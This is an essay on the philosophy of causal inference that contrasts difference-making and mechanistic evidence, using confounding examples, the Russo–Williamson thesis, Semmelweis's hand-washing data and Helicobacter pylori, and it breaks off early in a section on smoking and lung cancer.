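# Mechanistic and difference-making evidence: what each can show about causes

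## What a difference-maker is and what a mechanism is

Scientists, doctors and courts regularly have to decide whether one thing causes another, such as whether a drug cures an infection or a new timetable raises exam marks. They can compare cases that have the supposed cause with cases that lack it, or they can trace the steps by which the cause would produce the outcome. *Difference-making evidence* bears on whether the outcome changes when the supposed cause changes and other things stay the same. *Mechanistic evidence* bears on the parts, activities and organisation that link the cause to the outcome.

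A researcher can have evidence that a cause makes a difference without evidence of its mechanism, or the reverse. Asgari-Targhi, Asgari-Targhi and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Scientific Inquiry*, point out that a series of trials may leave little doubt that a drug cures a disease without showing how. A biochemist may know each step by which a compound acts on cells in a dish without knowing whether patients live longer after taking it. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that a causal claim normally needs both kinds of evidence. Their argument depends heavily on what "making a difference" and "mechanism" mean, and both have fairly exact definitions.

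### Making a difference

Hernán and Robins (2020), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, begin with a patient who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the transplant and Y(0) is the outcome without it, where 1 means death and 0 means survival. If Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, the transplant killed the patient. If the two are equal, it made no difference. Only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed, because the patient either had the operation or did not.

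Researchers mostly settle for the *average effect*, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over a population. It equals the mean outcome if everybody had the treatment minus the mean outcome if nobody did, so they can hope to estimate it from groups without knowing any single person's pair of outcomes. But an average effect of zero doesn't mean that the treatment affects no one. Hernán and Robins invent a family of twenty in which ten would die if all of them had transplants and ten would die if none did. The average effect is zero, yet the transplants would kill six people and save six others.

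The definition also needs a specific contrast. Aspirin has a defined average effect only when we specify the dose, the duration and the alternative, such as 150 mg a day for five years compared with none.

Groups that differ in treatment usually differ in other ways too. A *confounder* is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so it can make them vary together even when neither affects the other. An imaginary hospital has 200 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill, and offers an operation that has no effect on survival. Its surgeons prefer to operate on severe cases.

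| Patients | Deaths with the operation | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Within each severity group, the death rate is the same with and without the operation. The death rate in the bottom row is higher for patients who had the operation only because 80 of those 100 were severely ill, compared with 20 of the 100 who did not have it. Operation and death are correlated, but not *conditional on* severity, that is, among patients who are equally ill.

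A confounder can also reverse the apparent direction of a real effect. Hernán and Robins suppose that aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but that doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk of dying from heart disease. People taking aspirin could then die one and a half times as often as people not taking it. If doctors mistook that figure for aspirin's effect and stopped prescribing it, more patients would die.

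The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that keeps the two readings apart. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where one *observes* X. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody stepped in and *set* X. In the hospital, P(death | operation) is 0.42. For P(death | do(operation)), imagine the surgeons operating on all 200 patients: 50 of the severely ill would die and 10 of the mildly ill, which makes 60 in 200, or 0.30. If they operated on nobody, the figure would again be 0.30. With C for severity, the calculation is

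P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, C = c) · P(C = c),

summed over the values of C, which here comes to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5. The sum gives the right answer only if C takes care of all the confounding. Had the surgeons also favoured older patients, and had the hospital kept no record of age, the result could be wrong and nothing in the table would give warning of it.

Asgari-Targhi and colleagues call A a *difference-maker* for B if targeted interventions that set A to various values would each have led B to take some corresponding value. They compare such a cause to a handle.

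Randomisation deals with unrecorded confounders. If a coin toss decides who has the operation, then severity, age, genes and anything else fixed before the toss cannot influence the decision. Hernán and Robins count Y(1) and Y(0) among those fixed things, so the toss is independent of them too. The two arms of the trial are then *exchangeable*, which means that if the staff had mixed up their instructions and treated the other arm instead, the expected result would have been the same. In the imaginary hospital, each arm of 100 would have, on average, 50 severely ill patients, 50 mildly ill patients and 30 deaths. The correlation between the operation and death disappears, as it should, because the operation is useless.

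The method works just as well for everyday questions. Hernán and Robins imagine an experimenter on a pavement in Madrid who tosses a coin as each pedestrian approaches, then looks up at the sky on heads and straight ahead on tails. If 55% of pedestrians look up when the experimenter does and 1% when the experimenter looks straight ahead, the experimenter's looking up caused the difference. If the experimenter had looked up for men and straight ahead for women, a critic could have attributed the difference to how men and women behave.

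Assigning patients by coin toss balances the two arms only on average. A single draw may well put 57 of the severely ill in one arm, and an imbalance of that proportion becomes unlikely only in a larger trial. Random assignment also doesn't prevent bias that arises afterward, when patients drop out or don't follow their assigned treatment, or when doctors who know which arm is which treat the two differently.

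### Parts and processes

A perfect trial could show that an operation works and still leave the surgeons with no idea why. To explain why, they need to know the mechanism, a term that philosophers of science use in two senses.

The more common meaning of "mechanism" comes from Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), which defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their example is how a signal passes between two nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules of neurotransmitter, the molecules diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, and the second cell's voltage shifts. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. Organisation matters because the cells have to lie close together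 and the steps have to happen in the right order and at the right speed. In a diagram of the mechanism such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name that activity with a verb.

Most later writers now share a looser definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) sets out. This definition drops the word "regular", so something that works only once can still count as a mechanism.

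The other sense goes back to the philosopher Wesley Salmon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* explains that he treated causation mainly as a feature of continuous processes and only secondarily as a relation between events. His original test for a causal process was whether it could carry a mark. His favourite illustration is a rotating spotlight in the middle of a round building. The pulse of light that travels from the lamp to the wall is a causal process, because if it passes through a red filter, it stays red all the way to the wall. The bright spot that sweeps around the wall moves smoothly but isn't a causal process, because a red filter held against the wall turns the spot red only at the filter.

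The philosopher Nancy Cartwright found a counterexample to the test. Suppose that, an instant before the spot reaches the filter on the wall, someone fits a red lens to the lamp. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red, as if it were carrying the mark. To exclude this case, Salmon had to add the requirement that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had marked it. That is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so his definition of a mechanism now relied on difference-making.

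In *Causality without Counterfactuals*, Salmon (1994) therefore gave up marks and adapted a proposal by the philosopher Phil Dowe. On this account, a causal process carries a conserved quantity such as energy, momentum or electric charge, and two processes interact causally when they exchange such a quantity. If a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit a window at almost the same moment and the window shatters, the baseball broke it, because only the baseball delivered roughly as much momentum as the flying glass carried away. We don't need to ask whether the window would have survived without the baseball.

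That may be enough for physics, but Machamer and colleagues object that an exchange of conserved quantities leaves out most of what a biologist knows about how one stage of a mechanism produces the next. In medicine the two senses of "mechanism" tend to mix. *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) gives the example of a cancer, which might be explained by a process that carries something harmful from the environment into the body, the failure of the organised systems that normally prevent damage, and further processes that spread the tumour. It counts a process, an organised system or a combination of the two as a mechanism.

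Evidence is mechanistic because of its subject, whatever method produced it. Cell experiments, scans, autopsies, animal studies, simulations and randomised trials can all supply it. For example, suppose a drug is meant to prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure. A study that records both drug use and strokes across many patients is an *association study* of the claim that the drug prevents strokes. A trial that measures only the drug's effect on blood pressure is a *mechanistic study* of the same claim, because it tests one step in how the drug is supposed to prevent strokes.

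Asgari-Targhi and colleagues sort things rather differently, pairing mechanisms with laboratory work and differential equations, and difference-making with statistics. As a description of scientists' habits this is fair, but it makes a poor definition, and one of their own examples crosses the line. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe a population of prey, x, and of predators, y:

dx/dt = ax − bxy
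dy/dt = cxy − dy

Each term on the right stands for an activity. Prey breed (ax), predators eat them (bxy), the food lets predators multiply (cxy), and predators die (dy). Together, these activities form a small mechanism in the organised-parts sense. But we can also work out what difference the predators make by setting y to zero, in which case the prey would grow exponentially.

Describing a mechanism is also different from having evidence of one. Doctors once advised parents to lay babies on their fronts, reasoning that a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that the advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable cot deaths. Parkkinen and colleagues say that in many such cases the reasoning was based on little more than a compelling story that nobody had properly evaluated.

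### Suzy's rock

Most causes both make a difference and act through some mechanism, so difference-making and mechanisms are easy to confuse. Asgari-Targhi and colleagues distinguish them using the example of a young vandal named Suzy.

Suzy throws a rock at a window and the window breaks. Nobody else is around. Let Y be 1 if the window breaks and 0 if it doesn't. Y is 1 with her throw and would have been 0 without it, so the throw accounts for the whole difference in Y. A process also connects the throw to the breakage, as the rock carries momentum through the air from her hand to the glass.

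Suppose her friend Billy also wants the window broken. He is about to pick up a rock, sees that Suzy has already thrown hers, and leaves his on the ground. Y(1) is still 1, but Y(0) is now 1 as well, because Billy would have thrown if she had not. Her throw no longer makes a difference to whether the window breaks, although her rock flies exactly as it did before. Billy supplies a *backup mechanism*, which would produce the outcome if the first mechanism were absent. Living things have backup mechanisms too. A gene may regulate a biochemical process even though another gene would have regulated it in the first one's absence. A researcher who disabled the first gene and saw the process continue might wrongly conclude that the gene had no part in it.

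Backups lower average effects in the same way. Suppose Suzy breaks a hundred windows with rocks, and Billy is waiting at ninety of them to break the window if she doesn't. Without her, ninety would break anyway, so the average effect of her throwing is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, although her rocks broke every one. That figure is right for a neighbour who wants to know what share of the windows keeping Suzy at home would save, but badly wrong for a court that wants to know what share she broke. Comparing windows with and without Suzy can recover her full contribution if someone first stops Billy from throwing, but they would have to suspect he is there. Ned Hall, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, had earlier used cases like these to argue that "cause" covers two different relations, which he calls dependence and production in *Two Concepts of Causation*.

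In the last version, Billy tries to protect the window. Suzy throws a rock, and he runs across and catches it in mid-flight. The window would have broken if he had stood still, so his run makes a difference to it. Yet no process runs from Billy to the window. He starts a process that interrupts Suzy's, so the rock never reaches the glass. Suzy's throw does start a process, but it makes no difference to the window, which would also have stayed intact if she hadn't thrown.

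The two senses of "mechanism" lead to different conclusions about prevention. Dowe holds that causation requires a set of processes and interactions that physically links the cause to its effect, and therefore denies, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, that preventers are causes. The organised-parts sense allows preventers to be causes, since the thrower, the interceptor and the pane of glass are all parts of the set-up and blocking is one of the activities. Medicine relies heavily on blocking, since many drugs work by occupying a receptor so that something else cannot. The organised-parts sense is probably more useful for most sciences outside physics.

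A mechanism can operate without making a difference, as it does when Billy stands ready. Asgari-Targhi and colleagues think it plausible that the reverse, a difference with no mechanism of any kind behind it, hardly ever occurs. The exception they give is the entanglement of particles in quantum physics. Even when Billy intercepts the rock, his run and the rock's flight together explain why it depended on him whether the window broke. If Asgari-Targhi and colleagues are right, anyone who has found a genuine difference-maker can expect to find some mechanism too, though it may not be a single chain from cause to effect.

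## The Russo–Williamson thesis and the arguments for it

If nearly every genuine difference-maker works through a mechanism, then a scientist who claims that A causes B is also committed to some mechanism linking them. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, hold that medicine and public health base their causal claims on evidence of both physical mechanisms and probabilistic dependence, and that neither kind is normally enough alone. They also use this claim to support a theory of what causation is, but one can accept the claim without the theory.

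The thesis conflicts with common practice in evidence-based medicine, the movement to have doctors rely on the best current research. Proponents of the movement usually rank evidence by study design, with randomised trials and reviews of trials near the top. In the 2011 ranking from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, "mechanism-based reasoning" comes last. A ranking that a New York medical school used for teaching puts animal and test-tube research below opinions.

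### What the thesis requires

Williamson (2019) states the thesis more exactly in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*. To establish that A causes B, researchers normally need to establish both that A and B are "appropriately correlated" and that some mechanism explains instances of B in terms of A and can account for the correlation. They need to establish that the correlation and the mechanism exist, but not how large the correlation is or how the mechanism works in detail. Williamson intends this both as a description of how medicine has typically established causes and as a standard for doing so.

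A and B are appropriately correlated if they remain dependent when researchers hold fixed a set C of potential confounders. In symbols, P(B | A, C = c) differs from P(B | C = c) for at least one value c. The useless operation in the imaginary hospital fails this test. The dependence must also hold in the population, not just in the sample, where it could be a fluke. C should contain every variable that is a plausible confounder given current evidence. C will omit any confounder that nobody has reason to suspect, so even an established correlation may turn out not to be causal.

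Researchers have "established" a claim when it meets the standard for use as evidence in evaluating further claims. They need to be highly confident that it is true and that later findings won't overturn it. They can still be wrong. Williamson suggests that researchers once established stress as the principal cause of stomach ulcers, and that further work showed it wasn't. People can also act on a causal claim before it is established. For example, a health authority can reasonably adopt a cheap precaution on weaker evidence.

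The word "normally" allows two kinds of exception. The first is a backup mechanism, like Billy waiting with his rock, which can remove the correlation between a cause and its effect. Williamson gives a case where researchers can't restore the correlation by disabling the backup. An unstable atom decays to its ground state through one of two intermediate states. Both lead to the ground state, so entering one rather than the other doesn't raise the probability of getting there. Researchers can't remove the second route while varying the first, because an atom that doesn't take one takes the other. The second exception involves absences. Failing to treat a patient may cause a blood clot, but no process connects the missing treatment to the clot. Williamson says that such cases cause little trouble in practice, and leaves open how to amend the thesis to cover them. Neither exception covers a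 treatment that researchers have tested in excellent trials but have no idea how to explain.

### Ruling out other explanations

The main argument for the thesis starts from the many ways A and B can be correlated in data without A causing B. B may cause A, or a confounder may influence both. Doctors may treat the patients who receive A differently, or measure B differently in them. The sample may be too small, or the researchers may have measured so many outcomes that one was bound to correlate with A by chance. Two things can increase over the same years for unrelated reasons, as Williamson says of coeliac disease and HIV. Some correlations are between things that aren't separate, such as "consumption" and "scrofula", which are both old names for forms of tuberculosis.

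Knowledge of mechanisms helps eliminate these alternatives. It can indicate which of two variables acts on the other, which other variables might be confounders, and whether patients could have responded to the extra attention that came with treatment. Williamson gives the example of INTERPHONE, the largest study of mobile phones and cancer, which found a correlation between the highest levels of call time and certain cancers. A large Swedish study confirmed the correlation. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which assesses suspected carcinogens, judged the evidence for a mechanism weak and concluded that chance or bias was the most likely explanation, though it did not rule out that phones cause cancer.

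This shows that mechanistic evidence is useful, which hardly anyone denies, but not that researchers need it, because they have other ways to deal with most of the alternatives. Randomisation takes care of confounders, blinding prevents unequal treatment, and a larger sample reduces the role of chance. None of the phone studies had randomly assigned people to years of heavy phone use, and knowledge of the mechanism helps most in cases like this, where randomisation hasn't dealt with the confounders.

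Williamson adds a step to argue that establishing mechanisms is necessary as well as useful. If A causes B, he reasons, some combination of mechanisms must account for the correlation between them. So nobody can establish that A causes B without also establishing that such mechanisms exist.

The philosopher Alex Broadbent (2011) accepts the premise. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, he proposes that a general claim such as "smoking causes lung cancer" asserts that some mechanism, known or unknown, is responsible for the association. But he denies that we have to discover the mechanism before we are entitled to the claim. Turkish drinkers have known for centuries that adding water makes raki cloudy, and most of them had no idea why. Broadbent also argues that a general demand for mechanisms would make causal knowledge impossible. Any mechanism we found would consist of causal links,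 and each link would need a mechanism of its own, so we would either reach links with no mechanism beneath them or never finish.

These arguments count against having to identify a mechanism, but Williamson requires only evidence that one exists. A drinker who has seen raki turn cloudy a thousand times has good reason to think that something in the liquid is responsible, even without knowing what it is. The two philosophers therefore disagree less on this point than they seem to. But if a long enough record of the effect can satisfy the thesis, it is unclear how much of the thesis is left.

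### Explanation, prediction and other populations

Another argument starts from how people use causal claims. Doctors use them to predict what will happen if they give a drug and to explain why a patient recovered. An unconfounded correlation is enough for prediction, but explanation seems to need a mechanism, so a claim that has to serve both purposes would need both kinds of evidence.

Broadbent replies that something can be a good explanation even if nobody has explained it. In the 1850s the physician John Snow argued from door-to-door inquiries that the water supply was spreading cholera. Dirty water explained why some people fell ill and others didn't, well before anyone could say how it made them ill. Broadbent notes that if epidemiologists had accepted only explanations that had themselves been explained, they would have had to trace causes back to the Big Bang. The argument Broadbent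 is answering therefore gives a good reason to look for mechanisms, but a poor reason to withhold belief until somebody has found them.

Mechanisms seem to matter more when researchers want to *extrapolate*, that is, to infer that a causal relation found in one population holds in another. Trials often exclude people who are very old, very ill or pregnant, and doctors then have to decide whether to treat them. If the mechanism depends on parts that everybody shares, the result should hold for them too.

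IARC has made several inferences of this kind. It classed benzo[a]pyrene, a product of incomplete burning, as a human carcinogen although it had no human studies that measured both exposure and cancer. It relied on excellent animal studies and good evidence that the mechanism was similar in humans. IARC did not class d-limonene, which occurs in citrus peel, as a human carcinogen. The chemical causes cancer in male rats, but it does so through kidney damage that depends on a protein only male rats have.

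But a partial account of the mechanism can be misleading. By 1982, scientists had established that DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible, causes cancer in animals. In 2000, IARC lowered its rating of DEHP as a human carcinogen because the liver tumours in rats and mice seemed to arise through a mechanism that was not relevant to people. It raised the rating again in 2011, after further research suggested other mechanisms, some of which were relevant. Another mechanism can also counteract the known one. In the early twentieth century, the pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow showed that dietary cholesterol causes atherosclerosis in rabbits, and that the same mechanism is present in humans. But rats didn't show the same effect, probably because another mechanism cancelled it. Williamson thinks scientists were right not to treat the effect as established in humans, since people might have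 had similar protection.

Extrapolating from rats to humans also seems circular, because researchers would seem to need to know what the chemical does to humans before they could know that the two species are alike in the respects that matter. The philosopher Daniel Steel answers that they can compare just the stages at which the species are most likely to differ, for example by checking which enzymes break the chemical down. *On 'Stabilising' medical mechanisms, truth-makers and epistemic causality* (2012) criticizes Russo and Williamson on more metaphysical grounds, for relying on mechanisms as evidence of stability while rejecting the idea that the mechanisms' parts have causal powers or capacities. Toxicologists probably don't need to settle that dispute to compare enzymes.

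The argument from extrapolation is the best of these theoretical ones, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the thesis. It shows why mechanisms matter when researchers extend a claim to new people, but not that they need a mechanism to establish the claim for the people they have already studied.

### Childbed fever in Vienna

Russo and Williamson also appeal to history, and their best-known example is childbed fever, a bacterial infection that kills mothers after they give birth. In the 1840s Vienna's maternity hospital had two clinics, which usually admitted patients on alternate days. From October 1840 the first clinic trained male medical students and the second trained midwives. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant in the first clinic, introduced hand-washing with chlorine there in May 1847. His *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861) gives the number of deaths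 in each clinic.

| Years | Deaths in the first clinic (doctors) | Deaths in the second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1847 | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

These figures understate the gap before 1847, because in bad periods the first clinic sent its sick patients to the general hospital, which recorded their deaths as its own.

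The day a woman arrived largely decided which clinic she entered. *Semmelweis's methodology from the modern stand-point* describes this as in effect a randomisation, although nobody recognised it as one at the time. It was imperfect, because the first clinic was notorious and women tried to get into the second. Even so, the comparison was good evidence that something about the first clinic was killing its patients. It couldn't show what that was, because the clinics differed in several ways.

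Semmelweis tested some of the candidate causes. In *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, Scholl (2012) reconstructs his use of ten tables on overcrowding, most of which later editors cut as repetitive. Semmelweis used monthly births to measure crowding in the first clinic, and showed that over 76 months deaths did not rise and fall with it. In 24 less crowded months, the death rate was higher than in the busiest month. He also had women give birth on their sides, as the second clinic did, but this did not explain the deaths. The authorities had already made the two clinics exchange wards, and the deaths had moved with the first clinic.

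In March 1847 Semmelweis learned that Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, had died after a student's knife accidentally pricked his finger during an autopsy. The post-mortem findings matched those in women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis inferred that particles from corpses had entered Kolletschka's blood on the knife, and that doctors and students were carrying the same particles on their hands to women in labour. The midwives did no autopsies. Soap didn't remove the smell of the dissecting room from the doctors' hands, so he made everyone wash in a chlorine solution.

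The first clinic's death rate was 12.2% in May 1847, 3.0% over the rest of that year and 1.3% in 1848, when nobody died in two of the months. Semmelweis somewhat overstated his success when he wrote that the first clinic's death rate was below the second's from June to December 1847. His own figures rule this out. The second clinic lost only 32 women in the whole year, while the first lost 56 in those seven months, with a similar number of births. The first clinic's death rate did not fall to the second's until 1848.

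As Scholl points out, the fall in deaths is better evidence that washing saved lives than that matter from corpses caused the fever. If traces of chlorinated lime on the doctors' hands had cured the women, the figures would have looked the same. An outbreak in October 1847 gave Semmelweis further evidence. Doctors began their rounds with a woman who had a discharging cancer of the uterus, then washed only with soap before examining twelve other women in labour, eleven of whom died. He concluded that the harmful matter could also come from the living, and had the doctors use chlorine after every examination that might contaminate their hands. He later experimented on rabbits to test whether decaying matter could cause the disease.

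Many doctors rejected Semmelweis's claim that contamination caused childbed fever. Russo and Williamson attribute this to the lack of a mechanism in his evidence, and say the link was accepted only after germ theory was developed. If they are right, the case illustrates their thesis.

But documents translated in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) point to a different objection. In 1850 an editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* accepted that deaths had fallen but said something other than washing might be responsible, because epidemics of childbed fever were so erratic. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, thought the same. Their complaint was about confounding, and better comparisons could have answered it. For example, other hospitals could have adopted the washing, or the clinic could have stopped and restarted it.

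The critics also had some reason for doubt. In the first three months of 1847, before chlorine washing began, the clinic's death rate was already down to 3.2%, 1.0% and 3.6%. An early editorial in support of Semmelweis made the fall look more dramatic by using two exceptionally bad months, April and May, to represent the period before washing. Still, the clinic's annual rate had not been below 6.8% in any of the previous six years, so a full year at 1.3% is hard to attribute to ordinary fluctuation.

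Scholars disagree about the main reason for the rejection. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that Semmelweis reasoned less well than philosophers assume, which would make the resistance less puzzling. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) describes a study, co-written by Niklas Juth, that attributes the rejection to a poor fit with accepted ideas rather than to weak evidence. Juth's explanation is closer to Russo and Williamson's, but given this disagreement, the episode is weak evidence of how doctors normally judge causal claims.

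Broadbent draws the opposite lesson from the Semmelweis case. If Russo and Williamson are only describing what Semmelweis's contemporaries did, their account doesn't show whether those contemporaries were right. If they are recommending a standard, they must think doctors should have waited for germ theory, no matter how many hospitals cut their death rates by hand-washing in the meantime. Broadbent thinks such a standard would lead to deaths, and that it did in Vienna if it was the reason doctors were slow to accept hand-washing. He adds that Semmelweis's account of the mechanism, in which absorbed organic matter made the blood decompose, was wrong. We still accept Semmelweis's claim about hand-washing, so his account of the mechanism can't be what justifies it.

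Broadbent's objection is convincing against anyone who would have waited for germ theory. It is less convincing against Williamson's 2019 version, which requires only good evidence that some mechanism exists. By the end of 1848 Semmelweis arguably had such evidence from Kolletschka's autopsy, the October outbreak and a year of low mortality. But if his claim met the thesis's standard in 1848, defenders of the thesis can't also cite the wait for germ theory as evidence for it.

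### Helicobacter pylori

Stomach ulcers show another way a known mechanism can mislead. Doctors correctly understood how hydrochloric acid damages the stomach lining, but they missed that many patients had too much acid because of a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. When researchers proposed that ulcers were often an infectious disease, others were sceptical because they thought bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach.

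In Broadbent's account, the discovery that bacteria can cause ulcers began when researchers happened to notice unknown bacteria in ulcer patients. Observational studies and laboratory work followed, and one of the discoverers, Barry Marshall, drank a solution of the bacteria, developed gastritis and recovered after taking antibiotics. Broadbent argues that the case shows "find the mechanism" is poor advice, since doctors already had a mechanism and it distracted them from the more useful cause. But Marshall's experiment was itself a mechanistic study. It tested only whether the bacteria can inflame a healthy stomach, which is one step in the mechanism, and did not show how often they cause ulcers in the population. The researchers who changed doctors' minds used both mechanistic and difference-making evidence.

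### Three ambiguities

Much of this dispute comes from different readings of the thesis. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds three ambiguities in it and concludes that it is true on some readings and false on others.

"Mechanistic evidence" can mean evidence from a particular kind of method, such as laboratory work, or evidence about a mechanism. On the first meaning, the thesis would require every causal claim to have support from the laboratory as well as from trials. This is hard to defend, since a trial can be a mechanistic study.

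It is also unclear which mechanism researchers need evidence of. Broadbent's example is the Whitehall studies, which found that health among British civil servants varied with their social rank. Showing that stress *can* damage health identifies one way rank might affect health, but it doesn't show that stress harmed these civil servants. Researchers might also need evidence of only the single pathway from cause to effect, or of all the mechanisms that the cause sets off, including any that counteract the effect. The effect of cholesterol on a rat, for example, depends on all the mechanisms it sets off.

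It is still unclear how much evidence of the mechanism researchers need. They might need a plausible story, good evidence that some mechanism exists, or a confirmed description of every step. The advice about babies' sleeping positions showed that a plausible story is not enough. Requiring a full description would be too strict, since it would have ruled out accepting the benefits of hand-washing in 1848.

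Illari defends two weaker versions of the thesis and rejects the stronger ones. Williamson's 2019 formulation is weaker on method and detail, since it allows evidence from any source and requires only enough to establish that a suitable mechanism exists. It is stricter about the mechanism itself, which must actually operate and be able to account for the correlation.

### From the thesis to Evidential Pluralism

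Williamson and others have since developed the thesis into a theory called *Evidential Pluralism*, which they apply to medicine, social policy and law. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, set it out in a diagram. Studies are at the bottom and the claim that A causes B is at the top. Between them are the two claims that researchers must establish, that A and B are correlated and that some mechanism links them. Five labelled channels carry the evidence upward.

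| Channel | Runs from | To |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Association studies | The claim that A and B are correlated |
| α₂ | Association studies | The claim that some mechanism links A and B |
| µ₁ | Mechanistic studies | Particular features of the proposed mechanism |
| µ₂ | Those features | The claim that some mechanism links A and B |
| µ₃ | Those features | The claim that A and B are correlated |

Channels α₁ and µ₂ are the ones the original thesis would lead us to expect. Channel α₂ exists because a well-run randomised trial makes confounding an unlikely explanation of a correlation, and so gives some reason to believe in a mechanism. Channel µ₃ exists because knowledge of the mechanism affects how credible it is that a correlation in the data is genuine.

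Williamson illustrates µ₃ with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are too immature to do it. Observational studies suggested that the machine raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood very well how it worked. Researchers still ran a series of randomised trials, in which babies in the control groups died. The first trial had only one baby in its control group. Williamson agrees with the philosopher John Worrall that the trials were unnecessary. The size of the effect matters because few confounders could account for such a large increase. If survival had risen only from 20% to 23%, understanding the machine would have been a much weaker reason to skip a trial.

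Jones and colleagues separate two claims that earlier discussions often conflated. *Object pluralism* is the claim that researchers establish a cause by establishing both a correlation and a mechanism. *Study pluralism* is the claim that they should evaluate a cause by examining both association studies and mechanistic studies. A reviewer could consistently accept object pluralism and examine only trials, as long as the trials were good enough to establish the mechanism through α₂.

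Critics worry that study pluralism would let weak evidence into reviews. They point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the US Food and Drug Administration approved early, largely on mechanistic evidence, and that was later abandoned. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, thinks the approach would suit drug companies that want to avoid demanding trials. Jones and colleagues reply that the theory raises the standard for establishing that a treatment works, because reviewers have to be satisfied about both the correlation and the mechanism. A drug with a promising mechanism but doubtful benefits to patients should fail that standard, though regulators under pressure might not apply it so strictly.

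### Whether the thesis is trivial

Howick has also offered counterexamples. He says doctors accepted aspirin for pain, general anaesthesia, and deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease based on comparative studies, without knowing how the treatments worked. Williamson doubts this history, since aspirin and anaesthesia were arguably established before anyone tested them systematically. But he accepts that clinical studies alone can sometimes establish a cause.

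He reconciles this with the thesis by eliminating other explanations. If enough independent, well-conducted studies agree and find a large effect, bias, confounding and chance are no longer credible explanations for the correlation between A and B. Reviewers may also be able to exclude coincidental trends and overlaps in meaning, and know of nothing else that counts against a mechanism. In that case, the only explanations left are that A causes B or that B causes A, and either would involve a mechanism. If A came first, it must be the cause. The studies then establish that a mechanism exists without revealing any of its parts.

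This deals with Howick's examples but leaves object pluralism with very little content. If any evidence strong enough to establish causation also establishes a mechanism, the requirement for a mechanism never gives a reviewer a reason to reject a causal claim that the trials have already established. Object pluralism still rules out inferring a cause from a mechanism alone, or from a correlation that might well be due to confounding, but supporters of evidence-based medicine reject those inferences too.

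Study pluralism does conflict with their view, and its importance depends on how often trials meet all of Williamson's conditions. He says that trials very rarely do, and that he can find perhaps one example in IARC's evaluations, the mists given off by strong inorganic acids. But IARC evaluates suspected carcinogens, and nobody can ethically run a trial that exposes people to those for years, so trials are bound to fall short there. A regulator with several large trials of a new drug is in a much better position, and IARC's record is little evidence of how often such trials are enough.

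Even the best trial can establish causation only if nothing else counts against a mechanism. In 2001 the physician Leonard Leibovici published a tongue-in-cheek randomised trial of prayer. In 2000, someone had said a short prayer for a randomly chosen group of patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. Those patients had had shorter stays and shorter fevers than the others. Hardly anyone would conclude that the prayer worked, and Williamson argues that this is because well-confirmed science leaves no room for a mechanism. A statistician could reach the same conclusion by giving the hypothesis a tiny probability before the trial. Williamson objects that this probability is subjective, but deciding that science leaves no room for a mechanism takes judgement too.

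That judgement can go wrong, as it did with the ulcer bacterium. But doctors' grounds for thinking that bacteria can't live in a stomach were always far weaker than physicists' grounds for thinking that a prayer can't shorten a fever that ended years before the prayer. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer has to examine the evidence against the mechanism, and a ranking that puts all such evidence at the bottom gives no guidance on how to do so.

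## Smoking and lung cancer, and whether the mechanism had to be known first

Nobody has run a trial that assigned people to smoke for thirty years, so the evidence against cigarettes had to come from observational studies and laboratory work. Opponents of the Russo–Williamson thesis often cite this example because they think epidemiologists showed that cigarettes cause lung cancer before anyone had established how. Whether these opponents are right depends on how strong the observational evidence was and on what laboratories had already found.

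### Hospital patients and doctors

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis could explain some of the rise, but deaths increased as steeply in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals. The two main suspected causes were tobacco and polluted air.

Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals with 709 patients without cancer. Each control matched one of the cancer patients in sex and age group, and was usually in the same hospital. Anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 male controls.

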